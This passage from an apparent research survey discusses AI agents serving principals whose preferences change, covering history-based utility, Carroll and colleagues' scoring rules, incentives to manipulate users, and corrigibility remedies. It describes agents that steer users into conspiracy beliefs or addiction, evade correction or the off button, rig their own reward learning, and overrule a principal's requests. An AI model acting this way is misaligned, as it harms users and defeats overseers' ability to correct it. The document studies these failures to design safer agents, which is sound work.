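A history-dependent U would reach the same answer by another route. Machina leaves the outcomes unchanged and lets the mother's ranking of what lies ahead depend on the risks already run. U instead assigns different scores to "gets the treat after a fair toss" and "gets the treat with no toss" as separate outcomes, and expected values are then calculated in the ordinary way. Bradley and Stefánsson's *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* takes up the same debate for people who, like the mother, care about fairness.

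It is debatable whether this kind of dependence is a fault. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) examines the charge that people with non-separable preferences end up badly off by their own standards in some sequences of choices. It argues that these sequences do not show a person to be irrational if her attitudes to uncertain prospects are themselves among her ends, and not merely a guide to the outcomes. An agent with a fixed U over histories has an even better defence, because the splicing proof shows that it never abandons a plan in favour of something it ranks higher. But the woman with the unwanted salad can accept that her assistant is consistent and still ask why Monday's wish should have any weight on Friday. The answer may well be different for a passing fancy and for a considered request to be kept away from fast food for her health.

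### A consistent agent with an inconsistent principal

The splicing proof makes the agent's choices consistent with one another, but the principal can still change her mind, so the agent may refuse what she asks even when U counts only her satisfaction. Suppose there is an even chance that she will change her mind, and on Monday she tells the assistant to buy the salad. U assigns 8.5 to waiting and 7.5 to swapping, so the assistant declines. She may be grateful if she thinks its estimate of her is right, but if she is certain she won't change her mind, it has overruled both her instruction and her opinion of herself.

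With the function that counted both days, the assistant refuses her on Friday. She asks for a burger in the restaurant, and the assistant keeps the salad even though it could get her a burger for £3. A designer who dislikes this can make U penalise each refusal. But in the original story, with two £1 fees, any penalty above 2 points makes the assistant obey her on both days, so it swaps twice while still consistently maximising U.

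One might try instead to make the principal consistent. Hayashi (2024), in *Meta-preference, endogenous preference formation and dynamic choice*, models a person who can choose her later preferences, such as someone who has no taste for complex music but wants to acquire one. In each period she ranks combinations of what she consumes now, the life that follows, and the preference she will pass on to her next self. One axiom requires that, for any given next preference, she rank the lives that might follow exactly as a next self with that preference would. Hayashi proves that her utility today is then a function of what she consumes today and her next self's utility, the latter rescaled according to how today's self regards that next self. Her preference becomes a kind of capital she can invest in. In one application that capital is her patience, and she may give up consumption now to be more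 patient later.

The voucher woman does not satisfy this axiom. On Monday she ranks a salad on Friday above a burger on Friday, but on Friday she ranks the burger higher. Hayashi's model therefore cannot represent her. A fixed U for the agent can accommodate her, but only by deciding between her Monday and Friday preferences on her behalf, without removing the disagreement. Hayashi notes that in earlier models of changing preferences, a single preference at time 0 determines the person's whole life course. U plays the same role for the agent, although the principal may never have held the preference it expresses.

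Fixing U also makes it hard to correct, for the same reason that the rock-gathering agent avoided its user. The agent therefore has a reason to enforce the condition that nobody alters it, even against its principal.

### Evidence about a goal, or the goal itself

In the voucher example, what she wants on Friday determines which dinner is good on Friday. Her attitudes could also be evidence about something that does not change. If a patient reports pain on the left on Monday and on the right on Tuesday, the doctor need not conclude that the injury has moved.

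In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that learns its goals from such clues. As *Value learners & wireheading* describes it, the agent has a set of possible utility functions and a probability for each, which it revises as it acts and observes. To choose an action, it looks at every possible future. It weights each one by the chance of bringing it about, and scores it using the probabilities that the utility functions would have if that future came to pass. If the possible functions are U_1, U_2 and so on, the agent maximises

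Σ P(h | π) · [ Σ P(U_i | h) · U_i(h) ],

where the outer sum runs over histories and the inner sum over the possible functions. The part in brackets depends only on h, so it is itself a utility function over histories. Dewey's agent is therefore one example of the construction, and if it meets the four conditions, it is dynamically consistent.

Everitt and colleagues also note in 2016 that if learning replaces an agent's utility function, an agent that judges by its current function will want to turn itself into one that does not learn. Dewey's agent has no reason to do this, because what it learns changes the probabilities inside a utility function that stays the same.

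An agent that treats the principal's attitudes as evidence of what is good and an agent that treats them as determining what is good both maximise a fixed function over histories, so the formula does not distinguish them. They can still act differently. Suppose that one of the two meals suits the voucher woman, that this never changes, and that each time she speaks she names the right one with probability 3/4. At first the assistant thinks each meal is equally likely to be the right one. When she asks for the salad on Monday, the probability that it suits her rises to 3/4. When she asks for the burger on Friday, that probability falls back to 1/2, because two equally reliable but conflicting reports cancel out. If the right meal is worth 10 and the assistant is holding a salad voucher, keeping it is worth 5 and paying £1 to swap it for the burger is worth 4, so the assistant keeps the salad.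 If her Friday wish instead determines what is good, keeping the salad is worth nothing and swapping is worth 9, so the assistant swaps.

The assistant might reasonably trust her more on Friday, when she is hungry and dinner is close. If her Friday report is right nine times in ten, the probability that the burger suits her rises to 3/4. Paying for the burger is then worth 6.5 and keeping the salad 2.5, so the assistant swaps after all. If the assistant treats her attitudes as evidence, a later attitude counts for more than an earlier one only if there is reason to think it is more reliable.

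If the principal's words are evidence about a fixed fact, the assistant gains nothing by talking her into asking for a burger. Her request would only show that the persuasion had worked, so an assistant that reasons correctly would not change its probabilities. But if her attitude determines what is good, the assistant can make a burger the right dinner by talking her into wanting one. Dewey's formula does not prevent this by itself, since a designer could choose a rule for P(U_i | h) that takes her latest words at face value, however she came to say them. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, establishes when agents that learn their values have a motive to steer what they learn.

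Real attitudes often mix preferences with beliefs. In a DR-MDP, θ includes everything that affects how a person evaluates a step, including her beliefs and moods. If a woman refuses the salad because of a false rumour about the kitchen, her belief about the kitchen has changed, but her taste for salad has not. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* suggests that it would be strange to count this as a change in her reward function, and that U could score each step as she would if her beliefs were correct. Otherwise an agent might raise its score by deceiving her. However, the paper expresses doubt that anyone can reliably separate beliefs from preferences. Current methods for learning what people want generally assume that people choose well and with full information, so they may infer from a weak chess player's moves that he is trying to lose.

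## Choosing which of the principal's attitudes count

The splicing proof shows that an agent will keep to the plan that U ranks highest, whatever U rewards. Take three assistants in the original voucher story, where each swap costs £1. The first gives 10 points if the woman ends up on Friday with the meal she wanted on Monday, minus fees, so it swaps her burger voucher for the salad and keeps it. The second gives 10 points for the meal she wants on Friday, minus fees, so it keeps the burger voucher. The third, built by the restaurant, gives a point for every pound she spends on swaps. It swaps on Monday and swaps back on Friday, so she loses £2, as she did with the assistant that served her current preferences.

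All three assistants are dynamically consistent. Someone still has to decide whose wishes U should reflect, and from which day.

### When no policy suits every attitude

The decision is easy if all the principal's attitudes recommend the same policy. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll and colleagues call a policy π optimal with respect to an attitude θ if it maximises

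E_π [ Σ R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ],

the expected total when θ scores every step, including steps at which the principal feels differently. An attitude is reachable if at least one policy gives it some chance of arising, and normative ambiguity means that no policy is optimal with respect to every reachable attitude.

The woman's change of mind makes the voucher problem ambiguous when a swap costs £1, but not when it costs £50. At £50, she would rank leaving the voucher alone first on both Monday and Friday, even though her preferred meal would still have changed.

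If the principal's attitude is made part of the state, someone must still choose which attitude scores each step. Enlarging the state also hides disagreement between her attitudes at different times. People have opinions about times when they will feel differently, and a woman may be appalled today at the thought of being manipulated into contentment next year. With the enlarged state, each of next year's steps gets one number, and the notation does not show whether that number reflects her contentment then or her horror now. A separate function R_θ for each attitude records both evaluations.

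### Four rules

The paper compares eight objectives. Some are meant to limit the agent's influence on the principal. Four others differ only in which of the principal's attitudes they use to score each step.

| Rule | Utility of a history | Attitude that scores each step |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) | The one she has at that step |
| Final | Σ R_{θ_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) | The one she has at the end |
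| Initial | Σ R_{θ_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) | The one she has at the start |
| Privileged | Σ R_{θ*}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) | One that the designer picks, θ* |

Alice told her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food, then asked it for fast food. Which dinners she gets depends on the rule for choosing which of her attitudes count. Suppose the history covers ten dinners, and she changes her mind after the third whatever the assistant does. Early Alice gives a healthy dinner 5 points and fast food −5. Later Alice gives a healthy dinner −2 points and fast food 4.

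Under the real-time rule, the assistant serves Alice three healthy dinners and then seven of fast food, for a total of 43. Under the initial rule, it serves ten healthy dinners and refuses her requests for fast food, for a total of 50. Under the final rule, it orders fast food from the first evening, while she is still asking it not to, because her final attitude also scores the early dinners. This plan totals 40, whereas the real-time plan scored the same way would total 22. Under the privileged rule, the assistant serves whatever the chosen attitude favours.

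The argument for the real-time rule is that the person living through a moment should judge it. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to this rule, since a click reflects what the user wants at the time. But Alice's instruction was about evenings when she would feel differently. The rule gives it no weight on those evenings, so an assistant that follows the rule cannot hold anyone to a resolution.

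The real-time rule can also go against what every attitude prefers. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person in her ordinary state rates a step 5 if the assistant leaves her alone and 0 if it influences her. Influencing her puts her in a second state for the next step, where she rates being left alone 25 and being influenced 20. In both states she would rather be left alone. Over ten steps, leaving her alone totals 50, while influencing her at every step but the last totals 185, so the real-time rule favours influencing her.

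A defender could say that she is better off in the second state. That assumes a 20 in one state means more than a 5 in the other, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives no way to compare them.

The final rule relies on hindsight, since people usually know more at the end and have seen how things turned out. Developers who train a language model on people's comparisons of finished answers use something like this rule, assuming that reading an answer can change the reader's view. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses hindsight as a limit instead of a target. It measures how dissatisfied a person would be with the whole history, judged by her last attitude, and sets a tolerance for that dissatisfaction.

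Hindsight is less reliable when the assistant's choice has shaped it. On one common test, a nudge is legitimate if the person judges herself better off afterwards. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised the concern, which the philosopher Richard Pettigrew takes up, that she may approve only because the nudge changed her values. The scores also depend on where the history ends. If Alice went back to healthy eating at an eleventh dinner, including that dinner in the history would reverse the scores of the previous ten.

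The initial rule does what Alice first asked. It lets people bind themselves, and an agent cannot raise its score by making the principal easier to please. However, it takes no account of what she learns later. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot learns his preferences. If the chatbot keeps serving those preferences, it may still be encouraging the patterns after he would have come to question them.

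With the privileged rule, a designer can try to correct for ignorance and temptation, for instance by using the attitude that Alice would have if she understood her test results. Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition is an ambitious version of this approach, in which an AI would pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. θ* is difficult to find because nobody can interview the idealised Alice. The designer has to guess what she would say, and may attribute their own preferences to her, such as a dislike of fast food.

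Developers can also privilege an attitude by accident. If they train one reward model on feedback from many people in many moods, and the model cannot distinguish the moods, it learns a mixture that may match nobody's attitude.

### Derek the poet

Carroll and colleagues adapted another example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In their version, a man named Derek longs to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. He will not start on his own, but his assistant could motivate him. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life, and they score each step he spends as a poet at −10.

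To compare the rules, suppose the history lasts ten years, longing Derek gives 5 points to any year in which he is a poet, and both versions of him give 0 to a year without poetry. Suppose also that, if the encouragement stops, he gives up poetry within the year and begins to long for it again.

| Rule | Leave him alone | Encourage him for ten years | Encourage him for nine years, then stop |
|---|---|---|---|
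| Real-time | 0 | −85 | −85 |
| Final | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Initial | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Privileged (longing Derek) | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Privileged (unhappy poet) | 0 | −100 | −100 |

These rankings match the best policies in the paper. Under the real-time rule, the best policy is to leave Derek alone, and under the initial rule it is to make him a poet and keep him one. The initial rule's policy fits Derek's own preferences in the first year, but for the other nine he gets −10 a year for an ambition he no longer has. The paper notes that one can construct examples where this gap is as large as one likes.

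The final rule produces the oddest plan. The assistant keeps Derek in a life he dislikes for nine years and then lets him stop, so that at the end he longs to be a poet and approves of his ten years of poetry.

Carroll and colleagues think leaving Derek alone is the acceptable result, but they say readers may object to their verdicts. One could argue that Derek never expected poetry to make him happy, so his unhappiness does not show that the ambition was a mistake. But the poet in this example can complain of more than unhappiness, because he now wants to stop.

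Carroll and colleagues argue that even many examples of this kind may not identify the right rule, because two problems can have the same numbers but require different answers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and she gives −100 to being nudged to exercise. Once she has exercised, she gives 100 to being nudged. The scores are identical in the case of Bob, whom an assistant could turn into a conspiracy theorist. Many people would nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a formula that uses only the scores must treat them alike.

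The argument counts against the four rules as general-purpose formulas, but not against utility functions over histories as such, provided the history records enough detail to tell exercise from conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on leaving out such details, but doubt that designers could write down all the details that matter.

### Wishes that a person no longer has

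Parfit's original question was about past desires. A man's greatest wish when he was young was to be a poet, and that wish was not conditional on his continuing to have it. Now he has no interest in poetry. Does his old wish give him a reason to write poems?

Most people would say it does not. Parfit used this reaction against the view that a rational person gives equal weight to every part of his life. Someone who holds that view and thinks a life goes well when desires are fulfilled has to explain why the desires he will have in twenty years should count today when the desires he had twenty years ago do not. One alternative, which Parfit called the present-aim theory, is that a person's reasons depend on what he wants now. An assistant that reapplied this theory each day would be the original voucher assistant.

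Alice's case is the strongest objection to ignoring past desires. Her wish was about the times when she would no longer feel it. If it stopped counting as soon as she wanted fast food, she could never have asked for this kind of help.

One reply is to ask why the earlier wish went away. If Alice has seen another doctor and now thinks the first diagnosis was wrong, the assistant can drop her old instruction because it rested on a judgement she now rejects. If she is just hungry and still believes the diagnosis, the assistant can refuse her because her concern for her health is part of her present attitude. Neither case requires the assistant to give weight to a desire she no longer has. The reply is less convincing when someone has given up a sound judgement for a bad reason, and it requires the assistant to know what the person still believes.

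*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) considers a more drastic change. A young Russian expects to inherit large estates and means to give the land to the peasants. He suspects that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. She may feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that the man in front of her cannot release her from it.

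Parfit thought a person's earlier and later selves are bound together by degrees, depending on how closely their memories, intentions and character connect them. After three dinners, Alice is still almost entirely the person who gave the instruction, so on this view she has as much authority to withdraw it as she had to give it. If she asked to withdraw it thirty years later, the assistant would have more reason to treat the instruction as somebody else's.

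An awkward consequence is that the more foreign an earlier wish becomes to the person who must live with it, the less able she is to cancel it. The Russian's wife can defend holding him to his earlier wish by pointing out that the peasants still need the land. Alice's assistant can't appeal to a third party's needs, so holding a much older Alice to her diet is harder to justify.

### Pettigrew's weighted average

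Perhaps no single attitude should decide. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that a person whose values change should choose by a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves. He compares her, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, to a corporate body. Someone deciding whether to adopt a child now may prefer to stay childless but would, as a parent, be glad of the choice, and he thinks both views should count. If u_i is the utility function of self i and w_i is its weight, the group's utility is

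U(h) = Σ w_i · u_i(h), where the weights are at least 0 and add up to 1.

When each u_i is the total that one attitude gives to a history, putting all the weight on the first attitude gives the initial rule, putting it on the last gives the final rule, and putting it on a chosen attitude gives the privileged rule. The real-time rule instead scores each step by the attitude the principal holds at that step.

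At one of Alice's later dinners, let w be the weight on early Alice and 1 − w the weight on later Alice. A healthy dinner scores 5w − 2(1 − w) and fast food scores −5w + 4(1 − w), so the assistant should refuse her fast food if w is greater than 3/8. If w were less than 3/8 and the same weights applied to all ten dinners, early Alice would get fast food too. The designer could avoid this by letting the weights vary, with more weight on the Alice who is eating the dinner.

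A weighted average also improves on the real-time rule, because it ranks one history above another whenever every self does, provided the set of selves and their weights are fixed in advance. In the example where being worked on raised the person's scores, an agent maximizing this average would leave her alone. Agreement with the selves is no longer guaranteed if weight goes only to the selves that each history actually contains, because an agent could then gain by bringing about a self that gives high scores.

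The strongest objection is that averaging the scores requires a common scale. Multiplying all of later Alice's scores by ten doesn't change her preferences, but the assistant should then refuse her only if early Alice's weight is above 6/7. If the scores come from what each Alice says, each also has a reason to exaggerate. Carroll and colleagues raise this problem for real-time scoring and point out that if each self can respond to the other's exaggeration, the exaggeration escalates without end.

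One reply is to look for something whose value to Alice has not changed, such as an hour without toothache, and measure both sets of scores against it. This would make the scales comparable, but if her outlook has changed enough, there might be no such thing.

Even if the scales are comparable, someone still has to choose the weights. Carroll and colleagues warn that a person who reconsiders the weights at every decision may make inconsistent plans, even if each choice of weights is reasonable. A designer can restore dynamic consistency in an artificial agent by fixing its weights once, as part of U, but still has to decide which weights to fix.

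Paul objects to Pettigrew's approach because some experiences change people in ways they cannot foresee. Before having a child, a person cannot know how much her later self will value being a parent, so she has no value to put into the average. Pettigrew's approach can treat this as ordinary uncertainty by assigning a probability to each utility function she might come to have. Paul replies that someone who decides this way is not choosing authentically. That worry is serious for a prospective parent, but less so for an assistant ordering dinner, which has to rely on evidence about its principal in any case.

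### Recent work on AI assistants

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies Pettigrew's idea to assistants that model each user. An assistant that learns only from a user's record gives all the weight to her past selves. In the paper's model, stronger anchoring to past preferences lowered the population's utility across a range of conditions, though updating the user models faster may offset some of the harm. This is a reason to keep user models up to date, but it is weaker evidence about how to weight past and future selves, because any measure of the population's utility already assumes which preferences count.

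Updating quickly is also risky, because a new answer may be a slip. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people who judged who should receive a kidney and sometimes answered differently when the same scenario came up again. It distinguishes legitimate changes, which an AI should take into account, from illegitimate ones, which the AI might ignore. If a person's later answers reflect well-formed preferences, the AI should follow them. If her preferences have not yet settled, the researchers could show her more scenarios and wait, or follow her current answers and point out the contradictions.

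The real-time, final and initial rules select attitudes by date and ignore what caused a change in preferences, so they cannot express this advice. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) asks what would make such a change legitimate when the assistant may have encouraged it, but leaves the question open.

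## The agent's incentive to cause or prevent changes of mind

Because the principal's attitudes are part of each history, an agent that maximises utility over histories can influence them just as it influences vouchers and money. If some attitudes lead to higher utility than others, the agent gains by bringing those attitudes about.

The assistant in the meal example scores 10 for getting the woman the meal she wants on Friday, minus any fees. With a burger voucher, a £3 fee to swap it on Friday and an even chance that she would want the burger, waiting was worth 8.5. If the assistant can persuade her to want the burger without paying a fee, doing so is worth 10, because she is then certain to want the meal she already has. Persuading her is therefore the best policy, even though U has no term that rewards persuasion.

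An agent can also gain by preventing a change of mind. Suppose U gives 10 points if the principal's dinner on Friday is the salad she wanted on Monday, and she can exchange the voucher herself. If she stops wanting salad, she will exchange the voucher and the assistant will lose the points, so the assistant has a reason to keep praising salad all week.

### Influence compared with doing nothing

Whether an agent has influenced somebody depends on what would have happened otherwise. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* uses a policy of doing nothing at every step, π_noop, as the comparison. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over sequences of attitudes under that policy,

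P(θ_0, θ_1, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop).

A policy π influences the principal if it gives a different distribution. A utility function creates an influence incentive if every policy optimal under it influences her.

There is an influence incentive only if all of the best policies influence the principal. The voucher case has one because only persuasion reaches 10 points. If the Friday swap were free, waiting would also score 10, so one of the best policies would leave her alone and there would be no influence incentive.

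The definition is broad enough to include side effects. An agent rewarded only for behaving unpredictably has an influence incentive if its erratic behaviour happens to change people's attitudes. Everitt and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which the agent has an incentive only if being able to set the attitudes directly would let it do better. Carroll and colleagues prefer the broad definition because they doubt that side effects are generally harmless.

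The definition also doesn't separate bad influence from good influence, such as a maths tutor changing what pupils think of maths. And it requires a clear idea of doing nothing, which doesn't exist for a news feed because the feed always has to show something. Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as doing nothing in their news feed example, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

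### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob uses a system that can expose him to conspiracy theories. He is a believer after any step with exposure and in his ordinary state after any step without it. Ordinary Bob values each exposure at −100, while Bob the believer values it at +100. Ordinary Bob would not want exposure even if he came to believe the theories, and the believer would want it even if he stopped believing them.

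Suppose that a step without exposure scores 0. Under the real-time rule, which scores each step by Bob's attitude at the time, exposing him at all H steps totals

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2).

If the interaction lasts one step, exposure loses 100 points. If it lasts two, exposure ties with leaving Bob alone, so there is no influence incentive. If it lasts three or more, every best policy turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and over ten steps this earns 800 points. The threshold is the same if Bob gives 10 points to each step on which the system leaves him alone.

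The initial rule, which scores every step by the attitude Bob had at the start, protects him if he starts in his ordinary state. But if he is already a believer when the system starts, the rule gives +100 to every exposure. If a friend talks him out of his beliefs after four steps, he will rate a fifth exposure at −100, but the system will still count it as +100 and expose him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob for his preferences again every few months might not solve this, because by then the system may have made him a believer again, and he will ask for more exposures.

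Both failures can occur in the same setting. Overcooked is a cooperative video game in which players put onions into pots and deliver the finished soups. In Carroll and colleagues' version, a robot plays with a person who cares about the score and also prefers one of the two jobs, but her preference shifts toward whichever job she does. Each soup needs three onions but only one delivery, so a player who likes handling onions gets more enjoyment from each soup than one who likes delivering soups.

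Suppose she starts out liking only deliveries. Under the real-time rule, the robot has a reason to block the plates until she gives up and starts to like handling onions. Under the initial rule, it has a reason to keep her away from the onions, even when adding one to a pot would raise the score, because she might start to like handling them and do fewer deliveries.

The initial rule can also reward changing the principal's attitude, as it did with Derek the poet. In another example, a man drinks one unit of water a day and thinks he should drink two, but he always drinks one less than his target. If his assistant makes him anxious enough about dehydration to raise his target to three, he will drink two. This raises the score from −1 to 0 by his original attitude, but the outcome scores −5 by his new one.

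### Longer and shorter horizons

Influencing Bob has a cost at first, and a long enough horizon repays it. Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalises this to problems with two attitudes and no chance events, in which a particular action replaces the first attitude with the second for good. Write r for the average real-time score per step in the long run. Suppose that for some positive number ε,

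r(best policy after the change) − r(best policy without the change) > ε.

If the agent can score higher after a change of mind, the real-time rule creates an influence incentive whenever the horizon is long enough. The loss from causing the change is fixed, while the total gain afterwards grows with every step. If causing the change loses the agent 100 points and then brings one extra point per step, it is worth making once more than 100 steps follow it.

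The theorem does not cover Bob, who recovers if the system leaves him alone, although his case is similar. It also does not apply if the benefit fades. In one of the paper's examples, influence scores −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9 on the third and one less on each step after that, while leaving the person alone scores 1 per step. Influence totals 4 against 5 over five steps, 10 against 6 over six, and 15 against 16 over sixteen, so it is best only for horizons of six to fifteen steps.

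A short horizon is sometimes worse than a long one, as with clickbait. A reader at first enjoys a clickbait headline more than ordinary news, but it disillusions her, and she then values the feed less. Suppose that a trusting reader gives 5 points to clickbait and 3 to news, and a disillusioned reader gives 1 to anything.

A system that plans one step ahead shows the trusting reader clickbait. One that plans ten steps ahead shows her news nine times and then clickbait once, for a total of 32, compared with 14 if it had started with clickbait. If the system makes a new ten-step plan every day, it never reaches the last step, so it always shows her news. Lattimore and Hutter's waiting agent puts off its reward forever in the same way, but here the delay protects the reader.

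According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon also allows influence that takes many steps, so the change that removes the incentive for clickbait could create an incentive to get users addicted.

Developers may also have trouble telling how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a recommender always picks the video that it predicts will lead to the most total watching time over the session, and its developers keep retraining the predictor on the results. Each choice looks short-sighted, but if the predictions are accurate enough, the process converges on the policy that a learner optimising the whole session would reach.

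### Four objectives meant to limit influence

Changing the horizon doesn't reliably remove influence incentives, so Carroll and colleagues also examine four objectives designed to limit influence.

The natural shifts objective scores each step by the attitudes that the principal would probably have had at that time without the agent:

Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) · R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

The agent cannot raise its score by changing this standard, which still reflects changes of mind that would have happened anyway. But the agent may change the person. Without encouragement, Derek would have gone on longing to be a poet, so this objective favours making him one and ignoring his later unhappiness.

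The constrained real-time objective uses the real-time rule but allows only policies under which the principal's attitudes evolve exactly as they would naturally. The myopic objective maximises R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) at each step and ignores later steps.

ParetoUD, the paper's most cautious proposal, checks every attitude the principal might come to have. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total of policy π when attitude θ scores every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

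EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ.

From the policies that pass this test, ParetoUD selects a Pareto efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy is better according to one attitude and at least as good according to all the others.

| Objective | Ordinary Bob | Bob the believer | Derek | Trusting reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Leave alone | Leave alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait |
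| Constrained real-time | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |
| Myopic | Leave alone | Expose | Make him a poet | Clickbait |
| ParetoUD | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |

The natural shifts and myopic objectives still allow harmful influence. The other two objectives avoid it in these examples, but only by doing nothing. The constrained objective excludes any policy that changes the principal's attitudes, which in a DR-MDP include her beliefs. An assistant therefore breaks the constraint if it tells her something useful that she would not otherwise have learned.

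ParetoUD gives every reachable attitude a veto, even those that only the agent could produce. If some sequence of messages could make a user hate reminders, that attitude would count against reminding her of anything. ParetoUD also rules out encouraging Diana to exercise, because she scores it at −100 when she is tired.

ParetoUD permits influence when all the attitudes agree. In the paper's example, Taylor cannot decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Undecided Taylor, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher all think staying undecided is the worst outcome, so an assistant may persuade Taylor to take up either career. People's possible selves may rarely agree this much. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes the test, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

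An agent using ParetoUD can also act inconsistently over time. ParetoUD evaluates whole policies instead of assigning a number to each history, so the splicing proof does not apply to it. Suppose the first week of a two-week training programme scores 5 by one attitude and −2 by another, the second week scores −3 and 6, and doing nothing scores 0. The programme passes the test, with totals of 2 and 4. If the agent repeats the test after the first week, the remaining week scores −3 by the first attitude, so the agent stops. The total by the second attitude is then −2, which is worse than if the agent had never started. To avoid this, the agent must apply the test once and stick to the result.

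*Constructive Alignment* argues that designers should not try to eliminate an agent's influence on its principal's preferences, because such influence is neither bad nor avoidable. If that is right, a more realistic aim is to stop the agent from benefiting from influence the principal would object to.

### Compensating the agent for a change of goal

Everitt and colleagues' rock-gathering agent avoided its user to escape correction. In 2010 Stuart Armstrong proposed a remedy called utility indifference, which compensates the agent for exactly the utility it would lose by being corrected.

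Suppose the principal changes the agent's goal after partial history g. Let V_old(g) be what the agent would expect to score from then on by the old goal if it kept that goal, and let V_new(g) be what it expects to score by the new one. At the change, the agent receives

C(g) = V_old(g) − V_new(g).

If gathering rocks would have earned 9 points and gathering diamonds will earn 6, the agent receives 3 points when the user corrects it. If gathering diamonds will earn 12, it loses 3 points. In both cases its expected total is 9, the same as without the correction, so it has no reason to seek or avoid the change. Once the change has happened, the adjustment is fixed and the agent does best by pursuing the new goal.

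The agent has a single utility function over histories. It scores a history without a change of mind by the old goal, and a history with one by the new goal plus C(g). The agent is therefore dynamically consistent, although an observer would see its goal change.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) tested a correction term of this form in a simulated toy world, using five settings for how much the agent could delay a switch in its goal. Without the term, the agent delayed the switch, and in two of the settings the switch never happened during the run. With the term, the agent behaved identically in all five settings and the switch happened on time.

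The same method could protect Bob. With ten steps to go, the system loses 100 points on the first step by turning him into a believer and gains a total of 900 points over the other nine. If the designer subtracts 900 points for the change, the system would lose 100 points overall by exposing him, so it leaves him alone.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive way to compensate an agent for shutting down. The agent's reward for shutting down equals whatever it expects to get once it has reached a state in which somebody may press its off button. The agent then doesn't mind whether anyone presses the button, but it may still prefer not to reach that state. If it expects 6 points there and 8 on a route that avoids the button, it avoids the button. The paper suggests basing the compensation on what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown.

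Even correct compensation leaves gaps. *Human Control* (2023) lists three that Soares and colleagues identified in 2015: the agent need not preserve equipment it uses only for shutdown, make sure it receives the right instructions, or avoid building other agents that resist correction. An agent that expects the same score with or without a correction gains nothing from keeping the correction channel working, so it may let the channel fail to save a small amount of resources. Similarly, the compensated system has no reason to warn Bob if someone else is trying to convert him.

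A variant called causal indifference addresses some of this. It scores plans by what would happen if an outside intervention set the instruction, so the agent gains by preparing for whichever instruction arrives but not by influencing it. According to *Human Control*, this also gives the agent a reason not to build assistants that resist correction.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) converts any goal into one under which an agent accepts updates, and proves that no other goal with this property serves the original one better. The result covers updates that arrive through designated channels, so it may not apply when a principal changes her mind halfway through a conversation.

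### Learning that the agent cannot bias

Another repair treats the principal's words as evidence about what she wants, as Dewey's agent does, but restricts the agent's learning rule. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two such restrictions. In its example, a child will become either a banker or a doctor, and whichever parent the child asks settles which career is right. Being a banker is worth 10 if banking is right, and being a doctor is worth 1 if medicine is right.

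A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent cannot change. Let μ stand for a possible world and P(R | μ) for the probability that R is the right goal in that world. An uninfluenceable process gives

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h).

The history h affects only the agent's beliefs about which world it is in. The child's process is uninfluenceable if the parents always agree, because asking either of them reveals the same fact.

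A weaker condition is that the agent cannot shift the result on average. Let e(h) be the average of the possible goals after history h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from any partial history g,

Σ_h P(h | g, π) · e(h)

is the same for every policy π. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. Suppose asking the mother also costs one point whatever the right career is. The child still asks her and gets 9, although by either goal it would have been better to ask the father.

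If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because each career has a probability of one half whichever parent the child asks. But it is influenceable, because an uninfluenceable process would only reveal which career is already right. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", banking and medicine would both have to be the one right career, which is impossible.

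A process that passes only the weaker test can still give the agent a bad incentive. In the paper's chess example, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that changes its goal to making the other side win. A win for white and a win for black are each still the goal with probability one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent reverses its goal, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

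Armstrong and colleagues also give a method for making any learning process uninfluenceable, in which the agent uses what it would have learned if it had followed some fixed default policy. For example, an agent told to maximise the reward that somebody will write in an envelope has an incentive to write in the envelope itself. If the instruction instead refers to the reward that somebody would have written had the agent never been switched on, the agent gains nothing by writing in the envelope.

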